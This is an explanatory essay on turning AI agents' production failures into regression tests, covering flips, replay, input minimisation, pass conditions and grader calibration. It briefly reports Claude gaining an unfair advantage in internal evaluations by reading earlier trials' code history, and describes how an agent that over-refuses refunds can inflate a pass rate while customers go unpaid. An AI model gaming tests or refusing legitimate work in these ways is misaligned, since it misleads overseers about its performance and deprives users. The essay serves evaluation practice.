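# Evaluation suites built from production failures, and whether they reduce regressions in AI agents

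## What a failure-built evaluation suite is and what counts as a regression

An AI agent is a language model together with the software that lets it call tools and act over many steps. Companies use agents to answer customers, write code or look things up, and they frequently change the agent's model, instructions or tools. Any of these changes can break something that used to work, which engineers call a regression. A failure-built evaluation suite is a set of repeatable tests, each made from a failure the team has seen in real use. The team runs the whole suite before releasing a change, to catch regressions.

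Suppose an online shop has a support agent that handles 1,000 refund requests a day. Over several months, the shop's engineers have turned 50 of the agent's mistakes into tests. The old version passes 30 of them. The engineers revise the agent and run each test once, and the new version passes 47. Whether they should release it depends on where the 17 extra passes came from, and working that out requires a few definitions.

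### The parts of a suite

*Demystifying evals for AI agents* (January 2026), a guide by Anthropic engineers, sets out a usable vocabulary. A *case*, which Anthropic calls a "task", is one test with a fixed input, an environment for the agent to act in, and a pass condition. Suppose a customer asked the shop to refund a coat she had bought 45 days earlier, and the agent paid even though the shop only takes returns for 30 days. The case built from this mistake contains the customer's message, a copy of the order database as it stood that day, and the condition that the database shows no refund at the end.

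The *suite* is the whole set of cases. A *trial* is one attempt by the agent at one case. A *grader* determines whether the trial passed, and can be code, another model or a person. One case may have several graders. The *trace* is the full record of the trial: messages, tool calls, tool results and final output. Anthropic distinguishes the trace from the *outcome*, which is the state of the environment when the trial ends. For example, an agent that books flights may tell a customer that she has a seat when the airline's database holds no reservation.

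The *harness* is the software around the model, including the system prompt (the standing instructions that the model receives with every request), the tools, memory handling and settings. Anthropic also uses the term "evaluation harness" for the separate system that runs the cases and adds up the grades, which customers never interact with.

A suite runs the model and the harness together, so its results apply to the combination. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026), a technical report on testing agents, formally defines an agent as a prompt, a set of tools, a model with its version and sampling settings, and the control logic that connects them. Under this definition, changing any of those parts produces a different agent, even if its name stays the same. The shop's agent can therefore change without the shop touching anything, if the company that supplies the model updates it.

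### Where the practice comes from

Programmers have worked this way for decades. When they fix a bug, they add a test that would expose it, and they rerun that test after every later change. *Testing for Reliability*, a chapter of Google's book on running large services, recommends turning every reported bug into a test, which should fail until the bug is fixed. SQLite, a widely used database engine, has a stricter rule. Its developers do not consider a bug fixed until they have added tests that would expose it, and they have accumulated thousands of these tests over the years.

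Anthropic recommends starting an agent's evaluation suite with 20 to 50 simple cases from real failures, which can be found in the bug tracker and the support queue. It argues that a set this small is enough early on because early changes tend to have large effects. A mature agent needs more cases, and harder ones, because the remaining effects are smaller. This advice is based on experience with Anthropic's own products and its customers' products, and the guide reports no controlled comparison of teams with and without such suites.

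Google cautions that passing tests does not prove a system is reliable, although failing them generally does prove it is unreliable. The first claim applies fully to agents, but the second holds less well for them, for reasons explained below.

### Capability evaluations and regression evaluations

Anthropic distinguishes two uses of a suite. A capability evaluation measures what an agent can do well. It should start at a low pass rate, using cases the agent struggles with, to give the team something to work towards. A regression evaluation measures whether the agent still handles everything it used to. Its pass rate should stay near 100%, and a drop means something has broken.

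Once a team has launched and tuned its agent, the capability cases with high pass rates "graduate", in Anthropic's word, into a regression suite that the team runs continuously. Cases that used to test whether the agent could do a task at all then test whether it still does so reliably. A suite on which the agent scores 100% can reveal a decline, but it can't show further improvement.

A case made from a fresh failure starts as a capability case, whatever the team calls its suite, because the agent has just failed it. It becomes a regression case only once the agent has been fixed and keeps passing it. So the shop's 50 cases are two collections. The 30 that the old version passes are regression cases, and the target for them is 30 out of 30. The other 20 are failures still to be fixed. The combined pass rate of 60% is little use for judging either group, because it would be alarming for a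 regression evaluation but ordinary for a capability evaluation.

### Flips

Following each case across versions shows which cases have regressed. *AgentDevel* (Zhang, 2026), which describes a release process for agents, counts a case that passed under the old version but fails under the new one as a regression, or "pass-to-fail flip". It counts a case that failed before but now passes as a fix, or "fail-to-pass flip". It then divides the number of regressions by the number of cases that passed under the old version, and the number of fixes by the number that failed.

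The shop can't tell from the total score whether the new version broke anything. The new version passes 47 of the 50 cases and fails three. If those three were already failing, it fixed 17 of the 20 open cases (85%) and broke none of the 30 working ones. If all three used to pass, it fixed all 20 open cases but broke three of the 30 working ones (10%). If the three broken cases involve customers receiving the same refund twice, the shop would want to know before release.

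Researchers studying ordinary language models encountered the same problem earlier and called it "negative flips". Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, trace the term to 2021 work on language models by Xie and colleagues, which followed work on computer vision by Yan and colleagues. Sheng and Lu compared old and new versions of open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. On one set of programming problems, the old models solved between 121 and 296, depending on the pair, and the new versions failed between 17 and 40 of those. In another test, the older of two Qwen models correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, and its successor answered with the howler monkey. Sheng and Lu had each model always pick its most probable next token, which removes most of the randomness, so these failures are hard to attribute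 to chance. Because the tests used single questions rather than agent runs, they do not measure how often an update breaks a large agent that works through dozens of steps.

### What is different about agents

An agent may produce different results when it runs the same case twice. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that succeeds 90% of the time on one case and 50% on another. *Chronicle* (2026), a paper on replaying agent failures, points out that model output is not exactly reproducible even when the temperature, which controls the model's randomness, is set to zero. It also points out that retries and routing change how many times a step runs.

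A flaky test can pass or fail without any change to the code. Bhardwaj cites research that attributes 2 to 16% of test failures in large software projects to flaky tests. Engineers treat flakiness in those projects as a defect to remove, but it is inherent in agents, so one failed trial doesn't prove that anything has broken.

Bhardwaj accordingly changes the definition of a regression. In ordinary software, a regression test compares an output with the expected output, and any difference counts. For an agent, what matters is the probability of passing:

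p_new < p_old − δ

Here p_old and p_new are the chances that the old and new versions pass, and δ is how large a drop must be before the team cares about it. Suppose the coat case passed 95% of the time and now passes 70% of the time. With δ at 10 points, that is a regression, even though the next trial will probably pass. A case with an 80% chance of passing under both versions has not regressed, even if it passes a trial with the old version and fails one with the new.

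Researchers disagree about whether to judge regressions by single cases or by groups of cases. Zhang gives each case one result per version and treats every pass-to-fail flip as a regression, which is simple to act on but counts chance failures as regressions. *CASPER* (2026), a paper on choosing which tests to rerun, takes up an argument by Ma and colleagues for judging groups of related cases, because they consider one case too fine a unit and the whole suite too coarse. For the shop, such a group might be every case about late returns. Grouping is sensible where the groups are large, but 50 cases do not divide into many large groups. The most useful working definition is that an agent has regressed when behaviour that worked in an earlier version works less often in a later one. Under this definition, a single pass-to-fail flip is a reason to run repeated trials to find out whether the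 success rate has fallen.

The databases, websites and policies that an agent's tools read may also have changed since the original failure, as *Chronicle* notes, so rerunning the same request may not reproduce the same situation. Ordinary software has a similar problem. Google observes that engineers can turn logs of odd responses into regression tests for most bugs, but that this method doesn't work when a failure depends on earlier requests. Agent failures often depend on what came before, because a late mistake can result from a long chain of earlier steps.

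The model itself may change too. Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, warns that new model versions, edited prompts and updated documents can all alter behaviour with no visible change to the host application's code. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes a possible case. A database function that Claude Sonnet 4 wrote passed every test one day, and the next day the model's output failed a test for safe encoding. The paper interprets this as a sign of a silent change at the provider. That may be right, but the check was small and manual, and ordinary variation between runs would produce the same result.

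In conventional software, an engineer can often trace which parts of a program depend on a given file. Google describes a build tool, Bazel, that uses such a map to run only the tests a change could affect. Engineers can't narrow the tests this way when they change a system prompt, because the model reads the whole prompt on every request. For example, a line added to stop late refunds is also present when a customer asks about a damaged parcel.

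Commey (2026), in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, measured the side effects of general-purpose instructions by running two small models on three sets of 30 cases under five versions of the prompt. Prompts that were stricter about output format improved structured data extraction for both models. But when a block of generic rules was appended to the user's prompt, one of the models, Qwen 2.5 7B, fell from 26 passes to 9 on cases that required it to answer from supplied documents and cite them. The models were small and the block held several rules, so adding a single sentence to a leading model's prompt may not cause a drop of the same size. Leading models can still have this problem. In April 2026, Anthropic withdrew an instruction to be less wordy from its coding agent, Claude Code, after four days because, in combination with other prompt changes, it had hurt code quality.

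### Regressions in the agent, and bugs in someone's code

For coding agents, "regression" also means breaking a part of the user's program that worked before while adding a feature the user requested. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), a study of ten models working through long chains of requests, found that this was the most common class of first failure for every model, accounting for 37 to 55% of first failures. A language model assigned the labels, so these shares are only indicative. The agents mostly broke behaviour they had implemented earlier in the chain.

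That is a regression in the program, and the agent may be no better or worse than it was last month. The agent regresses when a new version succeeds less often than the previous one. If the new version breaks users' programs more often, that is also a regression in the agent. The subject here is regression in the agent. The term "fail-to-pass" can be confusing because coding benchmarks also use it for the tests of a program before and after the agent edits it, while a flip in Zhang's sense compares two versions of the agent on the same case.

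### Four explanations for 47 out of 50

The shop's pass rate has risen from 60% to 94%. Nobody made cases from the requests the agent handled correctly, so neither figure measures the share of the 1,000 daily requests that it handles correctly. The shop would like to conclude that reliability has improved, meaning that the new version handles these kinds of request correctly more often, for real customers as well as in the suite, and does no worse on the rest.

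The coat case passes if the database shows no refund, so an agent that rarely refunds anyone will pass it, as will one that hands every awkward request to a human colleague. If many of the 50 cases began as wrongful payments, a version that issues fewer refunds will pass many of them while honest customers go without their money. This is *capability loss*, a fall in useful work done that a higher pass rate on known failures can conceal. To detect it, the shop has to count the legitimate refunds the agent still completes.

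*Overfitting* makes the repair too narrow but doesn't make the agent less useful. The engineers could see the 50 cases while they worked, so one of them might have added a rule against refunds on coats after 30 days. The coat case would then pass, but the agent would still refund a customer who returned boots after 45 days. Only *held-out cases*, which nobody used to make or select the change, can show whether the repair also covers cases like the boots.

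Some of the gain may also be due to chance. If the agent gets a case right half the time, it has a one in four chance of failing that case on one run and passing it on the next, even with no change to the agent. Chance is unlikely to explain all 17 extra passes, but it could easily explain a few, and more if the engineers tried a dozen revisions and kept the one with the best score.

The same score of 47 could result from a mix of these explanations. For example, eight of the 17 extra passes might be real repairs, four might come from rules as narrow as the one about coats, three from refusals to pay and two from luck.

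## Turning a production failure into a repeatable test

The shop's 50 cases all began as entries in a log of finished requests. To turn an entry into a case, the engineers have to notice the failure, work out its cause, decide whether it belongs in the suite, and remove whatever didn't contribute to the failure. They then rebuild the situation the agent was in, take out the customer's private details, and check that the case detects the original mistake.

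### Finding failures, including those nobody reports

Complaints are the obvious place to start, and Anthropic suggests prioritizing them by how much each failure affected users. It also describes user feedback as sparse, self-selected, skewed towards severe problems, and rarely accompanied by an explanation. The customer with the coat had no reason to complain, because she got her money, but a customer whose valid refund the agent refused probably would. Engineers who read only the support queue will therefore collect mostly wrongful refusals, and those who audit only payments will collect mostly wrongful payments.

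Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, estimated how many failures go unreported by having Claude Opus 4.6 label 100,000 English-language ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. The model marked 63% of them as failures of some kind. Users gave no sign that anything was wrong in 79% of these failures and a clear sign in 12%, while the other 9% were mixed.

The 79% is probably too high for agents that hold longer conversations. In 63% of the sample, the user sent only one message and so had almost no opportunity to object to the answer. In conversations with several messages, 50% of failures were silent. Potts and Sudhof also gave 2,000 of the single-message prompts to newer models, which failed much less often. Most of their failures were still silent, but that is nearly guaranteed when no user is there to reply.

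Some users are also more likely to object than others. In *A paradox of AI fluency* (2026), the same two researchers had a model rate how skilfully users worked with ChatGPT in about 27,000 conversations. Among the most skilled users, 59% of failures were visible, compared with 12% among the least skilled. Part of this gap comes from how skill was defined, since the model rated users partly on whether they questioned and refined answers. Even so, a team that relies on complaints will mostly hear from people who push back, and they also tend to bring harder tasks.

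Reading a random sample of traces can reveal failures whether or not anyone complained. Husain and Shankar (2025), in *How can I efficiently sample production traces for review?*, list several other ways to choose traces, each with a limitation. A model that flags likely failures favours the kinds it can already detect. Sorting by extreme values, such as very long run times, may select traces with nothing wrong. They recommend including some random traces in every batch, because these can reveal a kind of failure that no existing signal covers.

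Random samples mostly contain routine requests, as Las-Casas, Papakerashvili and colleagues pointed out in *Sifter* (2019), a paper on sampling traces from large distributed systems. Suppose that each day the shop's agent pays one refund twice. An engineer who reads 100 of the day's 1,000 traces at random has a 10% chance of seeing it. Searching the log for traces with two refund calls on one order would find it, and Husain and Shankar recommend such targeted searches for rare failures. But the engineer has to know what to search for, so the first example often has to come from a complaint, an audit or a chance discovery.

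### Grouping failures and choosing which to keep

Two failures that look alike can need different repairs. The agent may have refunded the coat because it never checked the purchase date, and refunded a pair of boots because the database held the wrong date. A new instruction might fix the first problem, but the second requires correcting the shop's records.

*Pioneer Agent* (2026) describes an automated system that makes this distinction while repairing small language models in production. It sorts failures into clusters and labels each cluster as fixable or external. It then sends more inputs to the deployed model to check that the weakness is systematic. *ProbeAgent* (2026) does something similar for agents by turning proposed explanations into new executable tests. If the shop's engineers believe the agent ignores the deadline for every product, they can test late returns of boots, a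 lamp and a suitcase. If the agent gets only coats wrong, they need a different explanation.

Grouping also makes it easier to choose cases. Engineers don't need ten cases for ten late refunds with the same cause, and they can set some of the refunds aside as held-out cases. This makes it easier to follow Anthropic's advice to start with 20 to 50 cases from real failures, since a suite of that size can cover the most harmful groups without covering every incident.

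Some failures are too ambiguous to become cases. Anthropic suggests that two subject experts should independently reach the same verdict on whether a trial passed. If one of the shop's managers counts the 30 days from purchase and another counts them from delivery, the shop has to settle its policy before writing the case. Anthropic also recommends testing cases that call for the opposite behaviour. When it tested web search in Claude, it included questions that need a search, such as the weather, and questions that don't, such as who founded Apple. The coat case needs a second case in which the customer is entitled to her money.

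### Cutting a case to its trigger

The customer may have written five paragraphs about the coat, the weather and a previous order. A shorter message makes the cause easier to see, and programmers have an established method for shortening a failing input, called delta debugging. It removes part of the input and checks whether the program still fails. If the failure disappears, the part goes back in. The process ends when removing any single remaining piece would make the failure disappear. Engineers call the result "1-minimal".

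According to *DDOR* (2026), programmers first used delta debugging to explain regressions, by searching for which difference between a passing run and a failing run caused the failure. *Probing Model Signal-Awareness via Prediction-Preserving Input Minimization* (2020) describes how they also used it to shorten bug reports for the Mozilla browser, many of which contained long web pages or lists of user actions. *DDOR* uses the method to find the smallest part of a prompt that makes a language model refuse a harmless request. In an example about a security training exercise, that part was the phrase "create misleading and convincing hoaxes".

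The method can lose the original bug. *SEDCoT* (2026), a paper on translating old COBOL programs, gives the example of a program that crashes on both "abc" and "ab". Delta debugging shortens "abc" to "ab" because both crash, even if the crashes have different causes. Similarly, if an engineer at the shop cuts the purchase date out of the coat case, the agent may still issue the refund, but now because it doesn't know the date. The engineer should read the trace after each large cut and keep the original request alongside the short one.

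Each check is also less certain with an agent, because its results can vary between runs. If a shortened case passes once, the removed text may have triggered the failure, or the agent may just have succeeded this time, so the engineer needs several trials before deciding. If the agent failed because the conversation was long, shortening it will remove the failure.

### Freezing the environment

The coat case must hold the order database, the returns policy and the date constant, because the correct answer depends on all three. If the engineers copy the database but use the current date, a customer who bought her boots 20 days ago will be past the return deadline within two weeks, and the correct answer will change.

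Anthropic recommends starting every trial from a clean environment, because anything left over from earlier trials can affect the result. In some of its internal evaluations, Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the history of code changes from previous trials.

Large companies can struggle to recreate an old working environment. In *REAP*, Jha, Paltenghi and colleagues (2026) describe this as the "time travel" problem at Meta, where almost all code sits in one shared repository. Engineers can retrieve an old version of the code, but the search services that the agent relies on only index recent versions, and old tools expire after 30 to 365 days. Meta instead takes the current code and reverses only the change that the agent has to make. As the surrounding code changes, fewer old changes can be reversed cleanly, so Meta periodically replaces its tasks with new ones. A suite built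 from failures can't do this as freely, because a new task about a different problem won't show whether the old failure has come back.

### Replaying a recorded run

A team can avoid rebuilding the whole environment by replacing parts of it with fixed responses. *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (2026) describes tests that replace the model with a scripted stand-in and then check the trace. These tests use few enough resources to run on every code change, but an engineer has to write the script and may misjudge what the model would have output.

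*Chronicle* takes the responses from the failed run. Engineers mark each *boundary*, a point where the agent calls the model, calls a tool or decides which step comes next. Whenever the agent crosses a boundary in production, Chronicle saves the input, output and details such as the model version. It stores each crossing under its name and number, so the second model call is separate from the first.

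In a *full replay*, every boundary returns its recorded output, and only the ordinary code between boundaries runs again. In a *cut-point replay*, the engineers choose some crossings to run live and take the rest from the record. Suppose the shop has repaired the coat failure by adding a 30-day check to its refund tool. The test could run like this:

| Step | In the original run | In the test |
|---|---|---|
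| First model call | Asks for the order details | Recorded output |
| Order lookup | Returns a purchase date 45 days earlier | Recorded output |
| Second model call | Requests a refund | Recorded output |
| Refund tool | Pays the customer | Runs live, with the new check |
| Third model call | Tells the customer about the payment | Runs live |

The test sends the new refund tool the same request that the old one received, and passes if the tool rejects it. The live tool has to run on a safe copy of the payment system, because otherwise a failed test would send real money.

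Chronicle also checks that the new run still matches the recording. It answers the first order lookup with the first recorded lookup, the second with the second, and so on. If the new code looks up the order twice where the original did so once, the recording has no second answer, and the test stops with an error. It also stops if the new code makes fewer calls than the recording contains. The engineers then know they need a new recording. But Chronicle counts calls separately for each name, so it misses a change in the order of calls if each name still occurs the same number of times. It also misses any call that nobody marked as a boundary.

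The evidence for the method comes from six recorded failures that its developers built themselves. In one, a customer asked to trade about $1,000 of stock, but the tool read the amount as a number of shares and sold about $190,000 worth. In the others, an agent refunded the wrong amount, sent the wrong currency, emailed too many people, paid into a substituted account, or deleted a production file. For all six, the cut-point test failed with the original tool, passed with the repaired one, and passed after harmless edits. A comparison method that took every boundary from the record failed all three versions, because the repaired tool never ran.

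Full replay reproduced every run identically in 20 repetitions. But the benchmark uses a deterministic stand-in for the model, so this shows that the recording mechanism works but not how well replay handles a real model.

The developers also tested whether the cases would detect a bad repair. They made 192 versions of the repaired tools, each with one small deliberate change, such as replacing "greater than" with "greater than or equal to". The cut-point tests flagged 51 of them, and the comparison method flagged none. Of the 141 that the cut-point tests missed, 110 showed no difference relevant to the safety check on the recorded input. The other 31 changed details, such as a status label, that the tests are designed to ignore. None of the 141 allowed the recorded unsafe action.

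This is good evidence that a case can guard against one exact incident, but it also shows that one incident covers little. A case with a coat returned after 45 days gives the same result whether the limit applied is 30 days or 40. The shop would need another case, with a return on day 31, to tell the two limits apart.

Cut-point replay works best for fixes to the code around the model. If the engineers change the system prompt or the model, they have to run the second model call live, because the recorded call would repeat the old decision to refund. The new version might then look up another order or ask the customer a question, and the recording contains no response to either. To test these changes, the team needs a working copy of the order database and a person or another model to play the customer.

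### Removing private data

A trace may contain a customer's name, address and payment details, and every engineer who runs the test suite gets a copy of them. *Chronicle* therefore removes sensitive values before it saves anything.

*REALCLAWBENCH* (Lv, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a more elaborate process for building a public benchmark from people's work with OpenClaw, an agent that edits files and runs commands on a computer. All the sessions came from employees of the organisation that ran the agent, under its data-governance rules. The researchers screened the sessions for personal details, passwords and private addresses, and replaced these with substitutes that behaved the same way. People then reviewed every task and rejected any they couldn't make safe without changing its meaning.

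Removing private data from a test case can also remove the failure. If the shop's agent refunded the wrong person because two customers had the same surname, giving them different invented surnames would produce a case that always passes. The engineers should rerun the case after removing the private data to check that it still fails.

### Confirming that the case detects the failure

A finished case should fail on the version that made the mistake and pass on a version without it. Shi, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *From Software History to Executable Regression Tasks*, write this condition for ordinary software as:

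O_I(t) = FAIL and O_F(t) = PASS

Here t is a test, O_I is its result on the version that introduced the bug, and O_F is its result on the version that fixed it. One of their examples comes from Checkmk, a program for monitoring computer systems. A programmer had replaced a missing value with an empty list, so Checkmk could report a network link as down without evidence. The later fix came with five candidate tests. Four of them passed on both versions, so they couldn't detect the bug. Only the fifth failed before the fix and passed after it.

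A test that fails on the old version and passes on the fixed one may still be wrong, since a missing software library can cause the first failure. Shi and colleagues rerun each test in a fresh environment, then have a model compare the failure with the code changes to check that the proposed cause explains it. They validated 172 of 522 candidate bugs from 11 Python projects. Those candidates had already been through an initial screening, so a team that skips this validation can expect to keep some cases that don't test what it intended.

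The risk is greater if a language model writes the cases. In *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026), researchers inserted 60,780 faults into 145 historical code changes and had language models write regression tests for the faulty changes. The tests treated the faulty behaviour as correct for 8.4 to 16.9% of the faults, and they exposed faults less often than that. A model that writes the coat case from the trace alone could make the same mistake and require the agent to issue the refund, so it also needs the returns policy.

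With agents, it is harder to confirm that a test fails on the faulty version and passes on the repaired one. An unchanged agent sometimes passes a case made from its own failure because its results vary between runs, so engineers need to run several trials on the faulty version. When a failure is new, there may be no repaired version to test. Anthropic recommends writing a reference solution, a known correct result that satisfies every grader. In the coat example, this could be a polite refusal and an unchanged database. In Anthropic's experience, a case that a leading model fails on every one of many trials is usually broken.

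### Building tests from ordinary sessions

Some teams build their tests from ordinary use instead of from failures. Meta's REAP pipeline turns real sessions between programmers and a coding agent into a benchmark called Harvest (ProdCodeBench in an earlier version of the paper). Each task gives an agent the programmer's original request, then checks its work with tests that fail without the code change the programmer eventually accepted and pass with it.

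Jha and colleagues had to remove three main sources of error:

- **Untestable prompts.** Nobody can check a request to explain some code by running a test. A model reads the programmer's first message and decides whether it asks for something testable. Its decisions matched the researchers' agreed judgement on 87 of 100 prompts. REAP also removes prompts that identify the accepted change, because the agent could look up the answer.
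- **Misaligned tests.** A test may have nothing to do with the change. A second model reads the change and the test's source code, and discards the test if it finds no connection. It agreed with the researchers on 86% of 50 pairs, while the two researchers initially agreed with each other on only 70%.
- **Flakiness.** REAP runs each remaining test three times on the code without the change. The first two runs often fail because the test system is still starting up, so only the third counts. An earlier design used a single run, and let in tests that an agent could later pass without writing any code.

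The pipeline reduces tens of thousands of code changes to 132 tasks. Five models solved between 42.9% and 58.2% of them, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved the most. The three best models scored within about one percentage point of each other, less than the variation between runs. The benchmark also detected effects of the harness. Adding files of notes about Meta's code raised the score of a basic harness by 6.4 points, but did not help a more advanced one and sometimes slightly hurt it.

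Lv and colleagues measured how closely their tasks resemble the sessions they came from. They derived 281 tasks from 76,155 sessions in which the agent could use tools, then compared the two sets on task type and the numbers of user messages, available tools and tool calls. They used Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. The largest of the four divergences was 0.0448, for the number of available tools, so the tasks match the sessions closely on these features. The best of 14 models, Claude Opus 4.7, solved 65.8% of the tasks.

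None of the four features measures how difficult a request was or whether the agent succeeded, and the filtering probably affected both. Lv and colleagues dropped failed or unclear sessions that had no checkable end state. Harvest leaves out vague requests and every session that didn't lead to an accepted code change, and those sessions likely include many of the agent's worst failures. Jha and colleagues acknowledge that their solve rates describe the cleaner, testable part of the work. Both kinds of benchmark may therefore miss a team's most serious failures.

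### What a suite of failures can and cannot estimate

A random sample of requests can estimate how often the agent succeeds for customers. If the shop checks 400 random requests and finds that the agent handled 90% correctly, the true figure is probably within about three percentage points of that. If a benchmark has too many tasks of one type, the team can correct for it by weighting each type's pass rate by its share of real use. Lv and colleagues define a score of this kind.

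The shop can't correct its suite of failures in the same way, because it doesn't know how likely each failure was to get in. Before the engineers choose among them, the number of failures of one kind that they can collect depends on three things:

failures found = requests × failure rate × chance that someone notices

Suppose the agent wrongly pays 30 customers a day and wrongly refuses 10. If someone notices 10% of the wrongful payments and 60% of the wrongful refusals, the shop will find three wrongful payments and six wrongful refusals. Refusals will look like the larger problem in its suite, although wrongful payments are three times as common. If the shop then starts auditing payments more carefully, the suite will fill up with wrongful payments even if the agent hasn't changed.

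The suite is much better than a random sample at detecting the return of a rare failure. If the agent issued one double refund a day, a random sample of 400 requests would include it less than half the time. If a new version issued two a day, the sample's success rate would hardly change. A case built from the original double refund tests for the mistake directly in every trial.

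## Writing the pass condition

Whether the double-refund case catches a double refund depends on how the engineers write its pass condition. Suppose the shop owed the customer $80. If the condition requires the database to show an $80 refund, an agent that refunds the customer twice will pass. If it requires the refunds on the order to total $80, that agent will fail. If it requires exactly one call to the refund tool, that agent will fail, but so will one that correctly tries again after its first call times out without issuing a refund.

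### Checking the result and checking the steps

A pass condition can test the final state of the environment, whether the agent took required actions and avoided banned ones, or whether it followed an exact sequence of steps. In the counterpart to the coat case, a customer bought boots for $80 only 20 days ago and should get a refund. In the engineers' reference solution, the agent verifies her identity, looks up the order, reads the returns policy, issues the refund and replies.

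Suppose a new version looks up the order, reads the policy, and asks whether the customer would prefer another size, and only then verifies her identity and pays the refund. The engineers didn't expect this sequence, but it breaks none of the shop's rules. Another version pays the refund without verifying her identity.

| Run | Final state: refunds total $80 | Required action: verify identity before paying | Exact sequence of the reference solution |
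|---|---|---|---|
| Reference solution | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Unexpected order, identity verified before payment | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| No identity check | Pass | Fail | Fail |

Only the required-action check accepts the unexpected but valid run and rejects the payment to someone who may not be the customer. The final-state check accepts both, and the exact-sequence check rejects both.

Anthropic advises against checking for an exact series of tool calls, because agents regularly find valid approaches that the test's designers did not anticipate. In one flight-booking test, Claude Opus 4.5 found a policy loophole that gave the customer a better result, and it failed the test as written. An airline might not want its agent to use that loophole.

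In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) measured how often strict checks fail correct runs on a simulated refund desk. A small model, Qwen 2.5 14B, handled 60 requests, and in 47 of them it reached the right result without breaking any of eight coded rules. A check for the exact reference sequence failed 27 of those 47 runs, mostly because the agent had passed the request to a human colleague more than once. A looser check, similar to "trajectory inclusion" in the tool-use benchmark *TRAJECT-Bench* (2025), required the reference steps in order but allowed extra ones. It still failed 17 runs, in which the agent had handed over the request without checking eligibility. The desk's written procedure requires an eligibility check before money moves, and handing over a request moves no money.

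Final-state checks have the opposite weakness: they can pass runs that broke the rules. On the same simulated desk, a full-price refund issued without the eligibility check leaves the same database and the same reply as a proper one. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) used GPT-5 to look for hidden faults of this kind in runs that τ-bench counted as successes. τ-bench simulates customer service and relies heavily on the final state of a database to grade runs. GPT-5 found at least one fault, such as a broken policy or an invented price, in about 27% of its own successes and in 76 to 78% of Mistral Large 3's. Many of the faults were false statements to the customer, which a list of required tool calls would not catch either.

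A final-state check can also be too strict. Cao and colleagues found τ-bench cases where the written criteria accepted an alternative solution but the database comparison penalized any change to the records. The shop would make the same mistake if it required the database in the coat case to stay unchanged, because an agent that refused the refund and logged the request would fail. The check only needs to require that the order shows no refund.

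The shop has good reason to check a step when skipping it is harmful or risky even if the result is correct. If the agent pays the right person without verifying their identity, the result is correct only by luck. The shop also has good reason to check that the agent doesn't place an order before the customer confirms it or open another customer's records. The engineers should be able to point to the rule in the shop's policy that each of these checks enforces, and the check should cover nothing beyond that rule.

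Anthropic's sample refund case does roughly this. It combines a check that the refund went through with required calls to verify identity, pay no more than $100 and send a confirmation. But the sample doesn't specify that verification must come first, so an agent that paid before verifying might pass. The shop could instead build the rule into the refund tool, which would reject any payment to an unverified customer. A refund in the database would then prove that the agent had verified the customer, and the case could go back to checking only the final state.

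### Code, model and human graders

Code can check the final state and the tool calls. These checks are fast and cheap and give the same result every time, so Anthropic recommends them wherever possible. Their main weakness is that they reject valid answers in unexpected forms. *AgentRewardBench* (2025) compared automatic graders with expert labels on more than 1,300 runs by agents that use websites. The rule-based checks rejected many valid runs, so some agents scored lower than they did under the experts' labels.

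Code is less useful for judging the reply, because a grader has to understand the text to decide whether the agent explained a refusal clearly or promised a courier that nobody booked. Teams usually give this job to a model, which reads the trace and applies a rubric, a written list of what to check. Model graders can handle open-ended answers, but they cost more than code and may give different verdicts on the same trace. Human experts set the standard for both kinds of grader, but they are too slow and expensive to grade every trial after every change. The shop might therefore use code to check the database, a model to grade the reply, and people to check a sample of the model's verdicts.

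A case with several graders also needs a rule for combining their results. Anthropic suggests partial credit for tasks with several parts, since an agent that verifies the customer but fails to process the refund is better than one that fails immediately. That makes sense for a capability evaluation, but in a case built from a wrongful payment, partial credit could reward an agent for its polite tone even though it paid the wrong person. For such a case, the shop should require the agent to pass every grader.

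### Calibrating a model grader

To calibrate a model grader, the engineers collect traces from several versions of the agent, including plenty of failures. Two people label each trace as a pass or a fail without seeing the model's verdict. If they disagree, they clarify the policy or the rubric. The engineers then compare the model with the agreed labels and calculate two rates:

- **False-fail rate:** the share of good trials that the grader fails.
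- **False-pass rate:** the share of bad trials that the grader passes.

Teams can adjust the rubric and measure again, but they should hold back some labelled traces for the final measurement, because a rubric usually looks better on the traces used to tune it than on new ones.

Overall agreement can't replace these two rates. If 90% of the traces are good, a grader that passes everything will agree with the human labels 90% of the time. Researchers often report Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for agreement by chance:

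κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) had two people look for defects in 80 conversations with an ordering agent. The two agreed on 90% of the conversations, but because defects were rare, they would have agreed on 74% by chance. Their kappa was 0.61, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. In seven of their eight disagreements, one of them had missed a real defect, so a single person's labels are a weak standard for calibrating a model.

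Anthropic recommends using a separate model grader for each quality and letting it answer "Unknown" instead of guessing. Mohammadi recommends testing graders on pairs of traces that differ only in whether they contain a fault. A grader that fails both hasn't detected the fault. One small model in Mohammadi's tests caught 99% of the faults but also failed all 100 correct runs. The shop can get similar pairs from its own repairs by grading the original failure alongside a successful run of the repaired version.

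The number of labelled traces limits how precisely the engineers can know these rates. If a grader fails none of 100 good traces, the 95% confidence interval for its false-fail rate still extends up to 3.6%. The rates can also change with the software that runs the grader. Mohammadi reran one grader with the same model and instructions on a newer version of that software, and it failed 23 of the same 100 correct runs instead of 33. The shop should keep the grader's setup fixed while comparing two versions of the agent, and recalibrate the grader after changing its setup.

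### How often model graders are wrong

Published measurements of grader accuracy vary widely, partly because graders get different information. In Mohammadi's tests, a grader given only the customer's request and the agent's reply failed 33 of 100 correct runs. The same model, given every step and instructions to check each one, failed none of them. It also caught all 200 faults that left the reply unchanged, but only 9 of 50 runs in which the reply contained an invented promise.

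Mohammadi had inserted those artificial faults into correct runs. When a model drove the agent and made its own mistakes, the step-checking grader caught only 6 of 13 failed runs. The grader was Qwen 2.5 14B, and current models may do much better. Still, a team that calibrates only on artificial faults could overestimate its grader.

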